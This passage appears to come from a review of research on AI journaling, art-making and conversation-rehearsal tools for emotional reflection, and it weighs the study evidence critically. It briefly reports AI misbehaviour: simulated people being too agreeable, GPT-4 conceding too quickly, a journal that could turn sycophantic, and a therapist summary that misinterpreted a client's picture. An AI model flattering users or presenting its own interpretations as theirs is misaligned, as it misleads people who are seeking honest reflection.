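Writers can also get stuck halfway through. FutureLetter, a tool for writing letters to one's future self, offers help when the user stops typing. According to a review by Liu and colleagues, its developers randomly assigned people to receive sentences suggested by an LLM, questions to think about, or fixed messages of encouragement. The fixed messages are a useful comparison because simple encouragement might be enough to get someone writing again. The review, which covers how researchers build and test such tools, does not report which group did best.

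Bui and colleagues compared suggested text with questions in a larger experiment. They asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing either a letter to someone they appreciated or a reflection on what they were grateful for. In one version, GPT-4o suggested the next words after a pause of about a second, and the writer could press Tab to accept them. In a letter to "Baba", for example, it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." In the other version, after 20 seconds without typing, a question appeared beside the text, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's hobby.

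| Outcome | Suggested sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | Larger increase | Smaller increase |
| Balance of positive over negative feelings | Up by 0.8 to 1.6 points | No improvement |
| Life satisfaction and gratitude | Increased | Increased by a similar amount |
| Ease of use | Rated higher | Rated lower |
| Ownership of the text, divided between oneself and the AI | More to the AI | More to oneself |
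| Said the help made them think more deeply | 2% | 12% |
| Said the help interrupted their thoughts | 13% | 6% |

The suggested sentences seem to have left people in a better mood, but the difference was small on a scale from −24 to 24. Negative feelings also increased after the exercise, with no clear difference between the two versions. Perhaps writing to someone they missed, or had never properly thanked, made some people sad.

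The comparison also can't show whether any difference came from offering sentences instead of questions, because the sentences appeared sooner than the questions and in the text itself rather than off to one side. In the question group, 16% of people said the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% in the sentence group. Everyone had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than writing alone.

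Both suggested sentences and questions could interrupt people's writing. One person who received sentences had been following a thought, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing". Another found that reading a question made them pause, which brought up another question, until "it would snowball". But one participant who rejected most of the suggested sentences said they had still prompted new thoughts.

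### After writing: interpretations and links to old entries

EXPC Lab's *Augmentiary* offers interpretations of what the user has written. Eight regular diary writers used an early version for three days, which inserted interpretive sentences into their entries. They immediately rejected sentences that changed the facts or their intentions, and felt less like the author when they couldn't tell the AI's text from their own. They reflected more deeply when they had several interpretations to compare.

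The final version therefore offers nothing until the user has written a certain amount and selected a passage. GPT-4o-mini then suggests up to three interpretations in the first person, drawing on what the user has told the app about their personality, values and past. A separate function searches summaries of earlier entries for related experiences. Each suggestion ends with an ellipsis for the user to complete. If the user accepts one, it appears after their passage with a coloured highlight that fades as they rewrite the text.

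Twenty-five people used the journaling app Augmentiary for four weeks. In interviews, many said its positive interpretations helped them break out of negative thinking, but some found them too optimistic or felt that they came too soon. Disagreeing with a poor suggestion sometimes helped people work out what they felt. Links to old entries helped some participants see separate incidents as part of a pattern. In the first weeks, the app had few entries to draw on, so the links could seem repetitive or irrelevant.

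Some participants said they had become less anxious or had started to exercise. These accounts come from people who already wanted to keep a journal, and 23 of the 25 were familiar with LLMs. The study had no comparison group, so an ordinary diary might have helped them just as much.

When someone records a new memory in *Resonance* (2025), the AI suggests a future activity based on their past entries and asks them to imagine doing it. For example, it might suggest that someone who has written fondly about fishing with an uncle invite him for a walk by the river. In a two-week randomised trial with 55 people, *Resonance* reduced scores on a depression questionnaire. The trial was small and too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

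### Guided dialogue and action plans

Some systems guide the user through a whole conversation instead of asking one question. An early example is MindfulDiary (2024), which used GPT-4 to ask psychiatric patients questions to make keeping a diary less of a burden. *Micro-narratives* reports that the patients responded well to it.

Dialogue may help people name their emotions more precisely. Someone who starts with "I feel bad" might, after a few questions, arrive at "disappointed, and a bit envious". Disappointment and envy call for different responses, so the more precise description could make it easier to decide what to do. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 24-day field experiment with young adults, described in a review by Liu and colleagues. One group used an LLM chatbot to label their emotions in detail, while a control group used ordinary self-monitoring. Because both groups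 tracked their feelings, the design can help separate the effect of the dialogue from the effect of simply paying attention to them.

Socrates 2.0 helps people question a belief. If someone is convinced that one mistake in a talk will cost them their colleagues' respect, the system might ask what happened the last time a colleague made a mistake. Its developers worked with clinical psychologists. In a feasibility study, 61 people with mild distress used the system for four weeks and filled in symptom scales before and after. This kind of study mainly tests whether people can and will use a system, and this one had no control group.

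The review gives no outcomes for either study, but Liu and colleagues object that such tools take effort to use, because people must answer one question after another, and someone in acute distress may find it hard to concentrate. A long series of questions could be too much for the woman Siddals and colleagues interviewed who was sometimes too upset to know what to ask for. Singh and colleagues tested an app with 33 people for a week. It let users choose each time between a quick rating scale, a written reflection and a dialogue with an LLM, which is one way to reduce the effort.

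Kim and colleagues tried to turn reflection into action. For 15 days, 20 people recorded short voice entries about a recurring regret or wish. They also used a website to imagine how a situation could have gone differently, and then made an "if-then" plan. Someone who regrets arguing with their brother in the car might plan, "If he criticises my driving, then I'll wait until we've parked before I answer." Unlike rumination, the plan gives the person something to do the next time.

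Half the participants received one general prompt. The other half answered questions about five ways to influence an emotion:

- choosing which situations to enter
- changing the situation
- directing attention elsewhere
- interpreting the situation differently
- changing one's response once the emotion has begun

Both groups became better at adapting their coping strategies to the situation. The group with the detailed questions came up with more alternatives, made concrete plans and carried out more of them. But each group had only ten people, and the researchers had selected participants whose problems were at least partly within their control. The study had no comparison group without the tool.

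The software transcribed the recordings, but the researchers had written the questions in advance, and participants devised the alternatives and plans themselves. This suggests that a good set of fixed questions may do much of what people hope an AI journal will do. Few of the studies here compare fixed questions with an AI journal. MindScape's general phase came closest, but it used one very broad question and was always the second phase.

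### One diary entry and three AI responses

Suppose someone writes in an AI journal, "Mum rang while I was cooking. I said I'd ring back and didn't. I've felt off all evening." The journal could respond in three ways.

| Response | What the AI might write | What it leaves to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | "I feel guilty because I know how much our calls mean to her. I'll ring her first thing tomorrow." | Accepting, editing or deleting it |
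| Question | "What stopped you from ringing back?" | Finding the reason, naming the feeling and deciding whether to do anything |
| Interpretation | "Maybe I needed one evening when nobody wanted anything from me…" | Deciding whether this is true, then finishing or rejecting the thought |

The finished text names the feeling as guilt, which the entry never mentions, then explains it and solves the problem. The interpretation also gives a reason, but the writer can disagree with it more easily because it says "maybe" and ends unfinished. The question leaves the most for the writer to work out.

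Even so, the question directs attention to the phone call, as the other two responses do. The writer may have felt off since a meeting at four o'clock and delayed ringing back for that reason. Asking "When did you start to feel off?" would have allowed for this. A question can steer people towards the wrong explanation even when it leaves them to find their own words.

### Whose words and whose meaning

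The main objection to AI journals is that the model's words can replace the writer's own and change what the entry means. If the person in the example accepts the sentence about guilt, they may come to remember feeling guilty that evening. An app that searches old entries could later present guilt about their mother as a recurring pattern, even though the model introduced the word.

DiaryMate is an early journaling tool that uses a language model to suggest sentences. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people use it for ten days. The range of suggestions helped participants look at past experiences from several perspectives, but they also relied on the model too much and often favored its descriptions of emotions over their own.

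In the gratitude experiment, people accepted only about 12% of the suggested completions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more felt less ownership of the text and less control over it, with a correlation of −0.43 on the main ownership measure. They also rated the experience of using the tool more highly, but did not gain more in well-being. The correlations do not show which came first, because people who cared less about the text may have been more willing to accept suggestions.

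The evidence on ownership is also less consistent than the objection implies. When Bui and colleagues asked participants to divide ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those who got questions claimed more of it than those who got sentences. But the two groups did not differ significantly when rating how much the text felt like their own. The kind of help also had no effect on how much people revealed about themselves, as rated by another AI model. These ratings measure how personal a text sounds, however, so a moving sentence about guilt would score well even if the writer had felt none.

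Some participants worried about authenticity, and one refused to use the tool because AI "tends to erase personality" from writing. Another noticed that they became less involved as they went on and felt they were relying completely on the AI.

One possible remedy is to make people do more of the work. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) tested this in AI-assisted writing by making it slower or more laborious to submit a prompt. People wrote longer prompts, and the extra length and effort contributed to a stronger feeling that the text was theirs. But an app that people want to use every evening can't demand too much effort, and people in the gratitude experiment preferred the version that was easier to use.

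Augmentiary's ellipses and fading highlights serve a similar purpose. Some participants said the highlight motivated them to keep writing until the text was more their own. But the highlight tracks how much of the wording the user has changed. A person can completely reword a sentence about guilt without asking whether they felt guilty, so they may feel like its author even if the thought isn't their own.

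Users who decide when to ask for an interpretation and which one to keep have more control, but they can also avoid unwelcome ideas. Some of Augmentiary's participants worried that they would choose only interpretations that comforted them or agreed with them. A journal could become sycophantic in this way even if the model offered a fair range of views. EXPC Lab suggests that the app could notice when someone keeps choosing the same kind of interpretation, offer a different kind and explain why. This could broaden the person's view of an experience, but it would also give the AI more influence over what they write about.

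## Images, music and meditations made with AI

An AI journal can suggest a sentence that names a feeling, but someone who asks for a picture of their evening and gets a dark kitchen still has to decide whether the feeling is guilt, tiredness or something else. Some participants in the study by Capel and colleagues used AI to express themselves, mostly through images or music. Others had it make resources such as guided meditations, stories, prayer plans, quizzes and pictures to colour in.

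### From a feeling to a picture

R2 and R4, two of the researchers who took part in their own study, kept mood diaries in images. R4 had a history of poor mental health and had once tried to write down his moods, but felt that words didn't fully express them. He also couldn't paint or draw. He gave the image generator DALL-E 2 descriptions of his mood and what he was doing, along with a style. In one prompt, he wrote that he was on the bus and excited about work, and asked for a clear sunny sky in the style of Claude Monet. He arranged the images on an online whiteboard to follow his mood over two weeks, and planned to continue.

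An invented example shows how making an image can clarify a feeling:

1. A woman names her feeling roughly: she is low.
2. She turns this into a prompt, which needs a subject, colours and perhaps a style. She asks for an empty beach in winter, in grey watercolour.
3. The generator returns a beach with huge waves.
4. She sees that the waves are wrong, because they look furious.
5. She asks for a flat sea and mist instead.
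6. The new picture fits, and she realises that she isn't upset with anyone. She is worn out.

R2 described something similar with an image that had the right content and composition, but whose colours had the wrong mood. Going back and forth gave him time to step back and work out how he felt. It may be easier to see that a picture is wrong than to describe a feeling from scratch.

P10, a retail assistant, had long composed music to work through her feelings because she found them hard to identify. She used Soundraw, a music generator that offers a list of moods. Having to pick from the list made her think about which words applied to her. She compared the experience to jamming with someone who wouldn't judge how bad she was. Her account doesn't show how much the music added, since choosing the words might have helped without it.

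### When a wrong result helps

Art therapists often give clients homework between sessions, such as drawing something and writing about it. *TherAIssist* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an app for such homework with 24 clients and five therapists over 30 days. The client chooses a "brush" labelled with an object, such as a tree or the sea, draws a rough coloured shape and describes it aloud. The image generator Stable Diffusion turns the shapes and the description into a picture. A chatbot then asks about the picture, using questions that the therapist can rewrite for each client. The therapist can review the pictures and conversations before the next session.

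Clients completed 354 homework sessions. They spent about 11 minutes on a picture and, when they went on to discuss it, another 19 minutes with the chatbot. Ten clients said unexpected details in the pictures gave them new ideas. One client, C5, wanted clocks to express his guilt about time after losing people he loved, but the generator produced flower baskets. He wondered whether they stood for what time had brought. Another client, C23, drew a bedroom with a vase. When the generator added flowers to the vase, he could imagine their scent filling the room.

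Six clients, including C23, also complained that the generator sometimes failed to produce what they wanted. C20 imagined clouds raining on a perfect sea but never got the sea. He already had an exact picture in mind, so he learned nothing new about himself from the failure, whereas C5 could find a meaning in the baskets. A mismatch is also more useful if the user can correct it, because a user who gets the same wrong sea after three revised prompts learns only what the software can't do.

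Stereotyped figures are another problem. R2 and R4 were frustrated by images that ignored their prompts and by biases in the gender, age and skin colour of the people shown. If a man of 43 asks for a picture of his own exhaustion and gets a woman of 20, he has to deal with the mismatch before he can think about his mood. TherAIssist's developers built in instructions to give human figures Asian features because most of their clients lived in China, but developers of an app for the general public can't make the same assumption about their users.

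One therapist, T3, had the chatbot begin by asking whether the picture met the client's expectations, because she wanted to know if a poor match led to different thoughts from a good one.

Newer generators follow prompts more closely than these did, so users like C20 should be disappointed less often, but there may also be fewer welcome surprises like C5's baskets.

Surprises can also do harm. Clinicians interviewed for *Generative AI and Creative Mediums for Youth's Emotion Regulation* (Yoo, Munoz Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cautioned that vivid, unpredictable results might trigger trauma or reinforce unhelpful thinking. For example, a teenager who survived a car crash might ask for a peaceful road at night and get an image of oncoming headlights. The TherAIssist trial excluded people with serious mental health conditions, so it can't show how often they would be harmed in this way. *Not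 the happiest words came to my mind* (Kellerwessel, Kovács and Ujhelyi, 2026) did study a more vulnerable group, ten young adults at raised risk of depression who made images of themselves in Midjourney. The researchers see promise in a tool that needs little technical skill and gives quick visual feedback, but a pilot with ten interviews is too small to establish that it is safe.

### Why some vagueness is useful

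P9 listened to guided meditations at bedtime and was excited to have AI make one for her. At first it disappointed her because it used much the same words as her prompt, and she kept getting distracted by the thought that she had written them. When she played it again later, she had forgotten what she had typed, and this time she felt "it's like it knows me".

The meditation hadn't changed between the two occasions, so the difference came from P9's memory. More generally, a person can feel known by software that has only rearranged what they told it. P9 suggested an app that would build a meditation from pieces of her journal, so that it would be relevant but she wouldn't know what was coming.

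Capel and colleagues connect her experience with a 2003 paper by Gaver, Beaver and Benford on ambiguity as a resource for design. When the purpose is reflection, leaving something open can encourage people to supply their own meaning. Designers usually try to make things clear instead, and someone who asks how to care for a wound does need a clear answer.

It is difficult to decide how much to leave to the user's interpretation. *Mirror Ritual* (2020) describes a smart mirror that analyses the user's facial expression and displays a machine-written poem. Participants had trouble following poems that were too long, and were disappointed by very short ones such as "You are frustrated", which left nothing to interpret. Many enjoyed working out what a poem meant by relating it to events in their lives, and five of them (33%) found this cathartic. Others understood a poem but felt no personal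 connection to it. People are good at relating vague words to their own lives, so a poem that feels personal doesn't prove that the mirror read their expression correctly.

Poetry may also help people express what the philosopher Eugene Gendlin called a felt sense, a bodily feeling of knowing something without having plain words for it. One example might be a tightness in the chest whenever a certain friend rings. According to *Articulating Felt Senses for More Than Human Design*, people generally need someone to help them put such a feeling into words.

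In *Searching for the Words that "Feel Right"*, Núñez-Pacheco, Sanches and Olivares-Retamal (2025) explore whether haiku and an LLM can help with this. The review by Liu and colleagues (not the TherAIssist team) describes the tool as a chatbot that translates felt senses into haiku. A person with the tight chest could try a line about a knotted rope, find that it doesn't fit and ask for another. The review lists the project under autobiographical design, in which researchers develop a tool partly through their own experience of it. This approach suits sensations because only the person who has them can check the words against them, but people other than the researchers may find it harder to tell when the words fit.

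### Music and monsters from diary entries

Some tools write the prompt for the user. MoodMonster, which the same review describes, picks out emotion keywords from a diary entry and uses them to generate a picture of a monster. Seeing a bad mood as a creature could make it easier to look at from the outside. One of TherAIssist's therapists used the same idea when she asked a client to draw inner emotional "monsters" one week and positive resources the next. But that client had to decide what the monsters looked like, while MoodMonster's software does the first two steps of the cycle for its users. If someone writes that dinner with their father was "fine, as always", the software might take this literally and draw a cheerful monster, even if the dinner was upsetting.

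*NoRe* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) turns diary entries into music. After writing, the user chooses whether the music should maintain, amplify or moderate the emotion, and whether it should have lyrics. GPT-4o then writes a short description of a song, which the user can edit before pasting it into the music generator Suno. Suno produces two versions, and the user saves the preferred one with the entry.

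Before building the system, Park and colleagues asked 15 regular journal writers to rate music based on two of their own entries, one pleasant and one unpleasant. When GPT-4o had to follow fixed rules about emotion and music, such as a minor key, slow tempo and low volume for depression, the music scored 3.83 out of 7 for how well it reflected the entry. The score was 4.37 when GPT-4o could interpret the entry freely, but the difference is small and reported without a p-value. Music for unpleasant entries scored about a point lower than music for pleasant ones. One participant explained that with unpleasant emotions, even subtle details have to match.

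In the main study, 15 people used NoRe for a week and wrote 50 entries. On average, they rated the music 5.50 out of 7 for how well it reflected their writing. They agreed that NoRe helped them remember the day (6.08), regulate their emotions (5.56) and understand themselves (5.36). One participant, who tended to dwell on negative emotions while writing, found that the music afterwards brought them back to reality. Another found the music artificial.

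These scores are opinions about the tool, and the study had no control group. The researchers asked participants to use NoRe on at least three days, and participants averaged 3.3 entries each, so most did little more than the minimum.

Users changed the song description for 15 of the 50 entries. The median score for how well the song reflected the entry was 6.50 with changes and 5.25 without. One person had expected something joyful or relaxed, found the first version too fast and liked the slower one much better. This supports the idea that noticing and correcting a mismatch is worthwhile, although people who edited may have kept going until they had something they liked. The analysis also treated each entry as independent, even though the same people wrote several. Other participants wanted to make changes but didn't know enough about music to describe them. A list of moods like the one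 P10 used might have helped.

Participants seemed to want vaguer music when they felt bad. They chose lyrics for 11 of 17 pleasant entries but only 3 of 11 unpleasant ones. One person disliked hearing their negative feelings repeated in the lyrics and chose instrumental music to "just let it pass by". Another participant, P9, also disliked hearing her own words, but she found them distracting rather than painful.

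### Saving effort and losing surprise

With some resources, the user mainly wants the finished product. P12 asked ChatGPT for a bedtime meditation story based on her four-year-old daughter's interests and sense of humour, and read it from her phone as they sat in bed. She said it was a really nice experience. The time with her daughter mattered more than making up the story, which P12 said she wouldn't have had the mental energy to do herself.

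One participant, P27, painted at the end of the day and usually began with only a loose idea related to how she felt. When she tried an AI image for inspiration, it showed a detailed lemon on a branch. She could no longer imagine a different result, and felt that the image left no room for surprise or reflection. The image fixed details that she normally decided while painting, and making those decisions was how she relaxed. She might have minded less if she had looked at the image after finishing her own picture.

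P21 also painted to unwind, but she found AI images of nature useful as ideas for scenes. She may have wanted a ready-made subject, whereas P27 wanted to discover one. AI images can therefore help or hinder painters, depending on which part of painting they find restful.

### Making, choosing or looking

It isn't clear which part of these activities helps people. R4 only wrote a sentence, and the software produced the picture. Capel and colleagues found that people seemed to benefit even though they hadn't directly created the images or music. P10 chose from a list, and NoRe's users chose between two songs. Mirror Ritual's users only stood in front of a mirror and read. In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), 16 people spent 21 days with AI-generated images based on their personal data, and found emotional layers in it.

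Looking at something can take effort too. The people who found Mirror Ritual cathartic had to work out how a puzzling poem applied to them, much as C5 did with the flower baskets. The most plausible explanation is that people benefit from comparing what they feel with something outside themselves, no matter who made it. If so, an existing picture, such as one on a postcard, might help nearly as much as one generated for them.

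An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one of four activities for the same amount of time:

- generating and revising an AI image of their mood
- writing the prompt without ever seeing an image
- choosing the best match from a set of existing pictures
- drawing the mood with pencils

Neither NoRe nor TherAIssist had a comparison group, such as people doing something creative without AI. Without comparison groups, we can't tell whether any benefit came from making something with AI, from putting the feeling into words, or from choosing or looking at images.

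The TherAIssist paper cites two examples from before generative AI. In research by Smith and colleagues, homework that combined art with verbal exercises helped both patients and their caregivers to cope. In another project, therapists asked clients to look at, draw, photograph and write about the sky every day. These examples support making something and then talking about it, as TherAIssist users do, but the clients made everything themselves, so the examples don't settle whether making things with AI helps in the same way.

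The obvious alternative to NoRe is an existing song. People already choose songs to change their mood, and Park and colleagues cite studies in which listening to music lowered heart rate and blood pressure and reduced anxiety in medical settings. One NoRe user argued that it is hard to find an existing song that fits when one feels bad. Testing this would only require a second group that wrote in a journal and then picked a song from their usual playlist.

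### Art therapists' objections

The therapists in the TherAIssist study saw advantages in the app. One therapist, T4, had noticed that self-critical clients fear making something ugly, which adds to the pressure on them. With the app, clients needed only rough shapes, and client C23 compared it to a digital colouring book that let him concentrate on his ideas. The pictures were also useful in later sessions. C11 had drawn a bouquet floating in mid-air. When T4 showed it to her upside down, she said the flowers seemed about to fall and that she wanted to anchor them in soil.

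Sixteen of the 24 clients had no earlier experience of art therapy to compare with the app. The therapists had helped to design the app, so they may have been inclined to like it, but they still had several objections.

One concern was that the chatbot missed things a therapist would notice. When one client (C1) drew a large stone, a therapist (T3) would have asked what it represented, but thought the chatbot might not pick up on it. The developers suggest adding a model that can analyse the picture. Another therapist (T4) was wary of this because a model that recognised the details might interpret them and mislead the client. Her worry seems justified, since the app's summaries for therapists were supposed to avoid interpretation, yet one treated a client's picture of a can as a wish to escape reality, which a third therapist (T2) considered misleading. A chatbot that could analyse pictures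 but was limited to asking about them would meet both concerns.

The chatbot's questions could also be rigid. One client (C21) complained that it kept asking for the reasons behind everything, and a therapist (T3) said it sometimes kept asking when clients were reluctant to answer. A therapist can tell from someone's face or tone when to stop. Another therapist (T4) rewrote the instructions so that clients could choose not to answer, which helps those who are willing to say no. She also found that reading everything clients had done took a lot of time, since some used the app several times a day.

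T2 was concerned that clients blame AI when a picture disappoints them, and an unexpected symbol can make this worse. She said people rarely blame pencils for a bad drawing. T3's opening question about expectations gives clients a chance to talk about their disappointment, although it can't prevent it.

The hardest objection to answer with better software is that a screen has no texture or smell. C22 missed the smell of art materials and C23 missed the sound of pens on paper. Handling materials can be soothing, and people may express through pressure and movement what they can't put into words. The developers suggest 3D-printing the artworks, but this would give clients a finished object to hold without the experience of shaping it. They also describe a family therapy project that seems more promising. Family members made things with traditional art materials, an AI model generated images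 from what they made, and the family turned those images into physical materials for telling stories.

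## Rehearsing conversations and talking to simulated people

P8, a 19-year-old IT student in the study by Capel and colleagues, wanted to be more confident around other people. He had ChatGPT write stories about social situations he had found hard, with himself as a character. Then he changed the characters in his prompt and had it rewrite the story to see how things would turn out. Capel and colleagues call this social simulation, and he was the only one of the 29 participants to try it. Others, such as P13 before her dinner, asked for things to say but didn't play out the scene.

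P8 was too embarrassed to put the details in his diary or tell the researchers about them. If other participants felt the same, he may not have been the only one using AI this way. He said he had to describe each scenario very precisely and sometimes started again because the story had gone off track. He also wanted the stories to feel as if someone else had written them. He compared his tie to the characters to a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment, like a fan's to a celebrity), but said he didn't really feel it because he had made them himself.

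Capel and colleagues liken this to role play in therapy and suggest that it can help people refine strategies that will work in real life. Their study can't show that, because nobody observed P8 with other people afterwards. He also kept adjusting the stories until they ended the way he wanted. If he changed the other character instead of his own behaviour, he may only have learned what kind of person would respond well to him.

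### Changing one thing at a time

An invented example shows a more careful way to do it:

1. A shop assistant sets the scene. She has worked every Saturday for a year and wants to stop.
2. She asks a chatbot to play her manager, who is friendly, short of staff and quick to change the subject.
3. She writes, "I was wondering if I could maybe do fewer Saturdays?"
4. The simulated manager promises to think about it and asks her to work this Saturday.
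5. She runs the scene again with the same manager but a firmer opening: "I can't work Saturdays after the end of May."
6. This time he asks who will cover for her, so she prepares an answer.

She changed only her own words between the two attempts, but a model can give different replies to identical messages, so she would need to try each opening several times before concluding that the wording made the difference. In *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025), managers liked being able to go back and take a practice chat in another direction. One said it let them see how the other person might react. That person was a character the software had made up, so the managers' own staff may respond differently.

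### Practising a conflict

In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a system that adds feedback to this kind of practice. The system uses a theory that distinguishes between interests, rights and power. The shop assistant could appeal to interests ("I need time with my children, and you need the till covered"), to rights ("My contract says weekdays") or to power ("Change my shifts or I'll quit"). According to the theory, it is best to talk mainly about interests, because threats tend to provoke more threats.

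The simulated person starts out dissatisfied. After each message, GPT-4 identifies the user's strategy, suggests alternatives and scores how likely each is to calm the conflict. Users can also preview a likely reply to each version before choosing one. GPT-4 generates the simulated person's replies by picking a strategy and then writing a message that fits it.

The researchers added these steps because GPT-4 gave in too quickly when they simply told it to act out a conflict. It offered solutions even when the user had offered nothing. A version that only tracked how heated the conflict was kept responding angrily whatever the user did, and the full system fell between the two.

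To test Rehearsal, Shaikh and colleagues gave 40 Americans a four-minute video and a written summary of the strategies. A randomly chosen half also practised three conflicts with the tool. Everyone then had a text chat, ten turns each, with a researcher who acted out a conflict new to them and didn't know who had practised.

| What participants did in the final chat | Average uses with practice | Average uses without practice |
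|---|---|---|
| Discussed either side's interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Proposed a solution | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Used threats or coercion | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Appealed to rules or rights | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

The two groups did not differ significantly on a quiz about the strategies, so the practice seems to have helped people use the strategies more than it helped them name them. But it did not help everyone. One participant admitted being stubborn and not wanting a rude person to get their way.

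The test also closely resembled the training, because participants chatted with a researcher who followed the same theory as the software. The researcher retaliated against threats and gave way after repeated cooperation, whereas a real manager might stay annoyed or see a friendly proposal as weakness. The chat also took place straight after the training, with a stranger and nothing at stake.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only an immediate benefit. They also warn that the theory is Eurocentric and assumes both sides act in good faith, and that some conflicts are too dangerous to try to resolve. If a simulation of a violent partner calms down, the user could wrongly feel safe with the real one.

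### Four weeks of practice with Noora

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, reports a trial of practice over a longer period with Noora, a chatbot for autistic people who want help responding to other people's feelings. Noora makes a remark, such as saying that its job is too stressful. The user decides whether the remark is positive, negative or neutral and then replies, and GPT-4 grades the reply and comments on it. The researchers wrote or checked all the remarks in advance, so users direct the conversation much less than P8 did.

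Thirty autistic people aged 11 to 35 took part. Half used Noora for about four weeks, while the others stayed on a waiting list. Before and after this period, each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a specialist, who mentioned at least five good or bad events. The share of empathetic replies rose from 16.67% to 50.94% in the Noora group and from 28.87% to 31.40% in the waiting-list group. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know which group the participant was in.

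This is stronger evidence that practice carries over to conversations with people, because participants spoke with someone who did not grade each reply aloud. But the specialist's remarks were much like Noora's, and there were only five, so one more good reply could raise a participant's score by 20 points. The Noora group also started with lower scores and had more room to improve.

Because of a technical fault in the trial, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some remarks that did not call for empathy. The researchers replaced those participants with ten others, which weakens the random assignment. The reported average gain of 37.67 points also doesn't match the group's averages before and after, which differ by 34.27.

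*Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a second study, which tested Noora with three autistic interns at a hospital. In brief, unannounced conversations, their job coaches brought up things like a mistake at work. One intern responded with empathy about half the time before starting Noora and 75% to 100% of the time afterward. The other two also improved. The interns started at different times, which makes it less likely that something else caused all three improvements, but the coaches recorded the results themselves.

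Neither study reports whether friends or colleagues felt better understood, and they may disagree with a grader about what makes a good reply. When one user answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too", Noora marked the reply wrong because it shifted attention to the user. Two human raters thought it was fine, and many stressed people would probably agree with them.

### Practice with and without feedback

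Practice alone may do very little. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort AI characters with problems such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Each person had three four-minute chats. The researchers randomly assigned them to get no feedback, two short instructional videos, comments from an AI coach, or both the videos and the coach.

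Only 2.9% of those without feedback improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who saw the videos, 21.6% of those with the coach and 26.3% of those with both. The coach led people to ask more questions and give less unwanted advice. P8 had no coach, so his only feedback was how each story turned out.

These results don't show that the skills carry over to conversations with people, because participants talked only to AI characters. An AI model also scored their messages, although human raters tended to agree with it about which conversations were more empathetic. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It tested 94 novice counsellors before and after training, but both tests used simulated patients.

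### Replies that come too easily

Models tend to agree with their users, which is a particular problem when they play someone who would not agree. Simulated strangers can also be too helpful. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), people practised research interviews with simulated interviewees. One user said their answers "covered everything", so she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions, whereas real interviewees reveal things bit by bit. In *Designing Conversational AI to Support Think-Aloud Practice in Technical Interview Preparation* (2025), users of a simulated job interviewer noticed that it was overly positive.

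This may be worse in family conversations. If a teenager's father tends to say "fine" and leave the room, the teenager learns little from practising with a simulated father who explains his feelings in full sentences. The teenager can tell the model to give short answers or walk out, but it may overdo this, like the version of Rehearsal that never calmed down. A text chat also doesn't require the teenager to speak while upset. One manager with experience in the military and finance said of workplace training that people still need to practise with other people, because the pressure can be higher.

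*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) looked at how trainee counsellors communicated with simulated clients and with people playing clients, and found both similarities and differences. The simulated clients ran on Mixtral 8x7B, an old model, so newer ones may be more realistic. If trainees speak differently to software, they may be practising a slightly different skill from the one they need.

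### Messages nobody sends

A simulation of someone the user knows also depends on the user's description, which can be wrong. In *The Words That Can't Be Shared*, Yin and Xiao (2026) interviewed 20 people, mostly young women, who had written messages to partners, friends, relatives or teachers without sending them. Most had intended to send them but were afraid of the response. During a break-up, one woman (P4) wrote an angry letter to her ex, convinced he didn't care. When she met him later, she realised he would have cried if he had read it.

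If P4 had asked a chatbot to play her ex, she would probably have described him as indifferent, and the chatbot's cold replies would have seemed to prove her right. A more capable model could not have corrected this without other information about him. She could have asked for two versions of him, one who didn't care and one who was hurt but hid it. This would have reminded her that she was guessing, though it would not have shown her which version was true.

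Unsent messages can be a form of rehearsal. One woman (P3) typed out everything her husband had done to annoy her, left it unsent, and went back to it when she had a moment. But another participant (P11) had put off contacting a relative for years, partly because it was easier to imagine what could go wrong.

Eight of the participants then tried nine versions of a notes app. In one, GPT-4o commented on the message and suggested changes. Most liked the reassurance, though several found it generic, and one compared it to a friend who wouldn't judge them unprompted. In another version, a synthetic voice read the message back, and one woman noticed how harsh it sounded. Hearing it let her imagine receiving the message, and the software didn't have to guess what the recipient was like.

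One version sent the message automatically after a set time, which made almost all participants uncomfortable. Some thought it could end their indecision, but participants generally wanted to choose for themselves, even when choosing was unpleasant. None of the versions had the AI answer as the recipient, so the study doesn't show whether people would want that.

### A conversation with one's future self

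People can also chat with an AI character that represents their future self, on a website described in *Future You* (2024). It is meant to increase future self-continuity, which is how connected people feel to the person they will become. The researchers asked, for example, how vividly people could imagine their future selves and how positively they regarded them. They report that a conversation increased this sense of connection and reduced anxiety and negative emotions.

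Feeling closer to their future self may not lead people to act in its interests. Researchers would need to follow people for months to find out whether such a conversation affects how they save, study or look after their health.

The reassurance could also be misleading. Someone thinking of leaving a secure job might ask their simulated future self whether it worked out. A reassuring answer could reduce their anxiety, but the model can't predict the future any better than they can. Nobody can compare the simulated self with the real one, as P4 could eventually do with her ex.

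### How to test whether practice carries over

Lynn Koegel, who led the Noora trial, told Stanford (2025) that much AI research shows autistic people improving within a program without showing that the improvement carries over to real life. The same evidence is missing for anyone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot.

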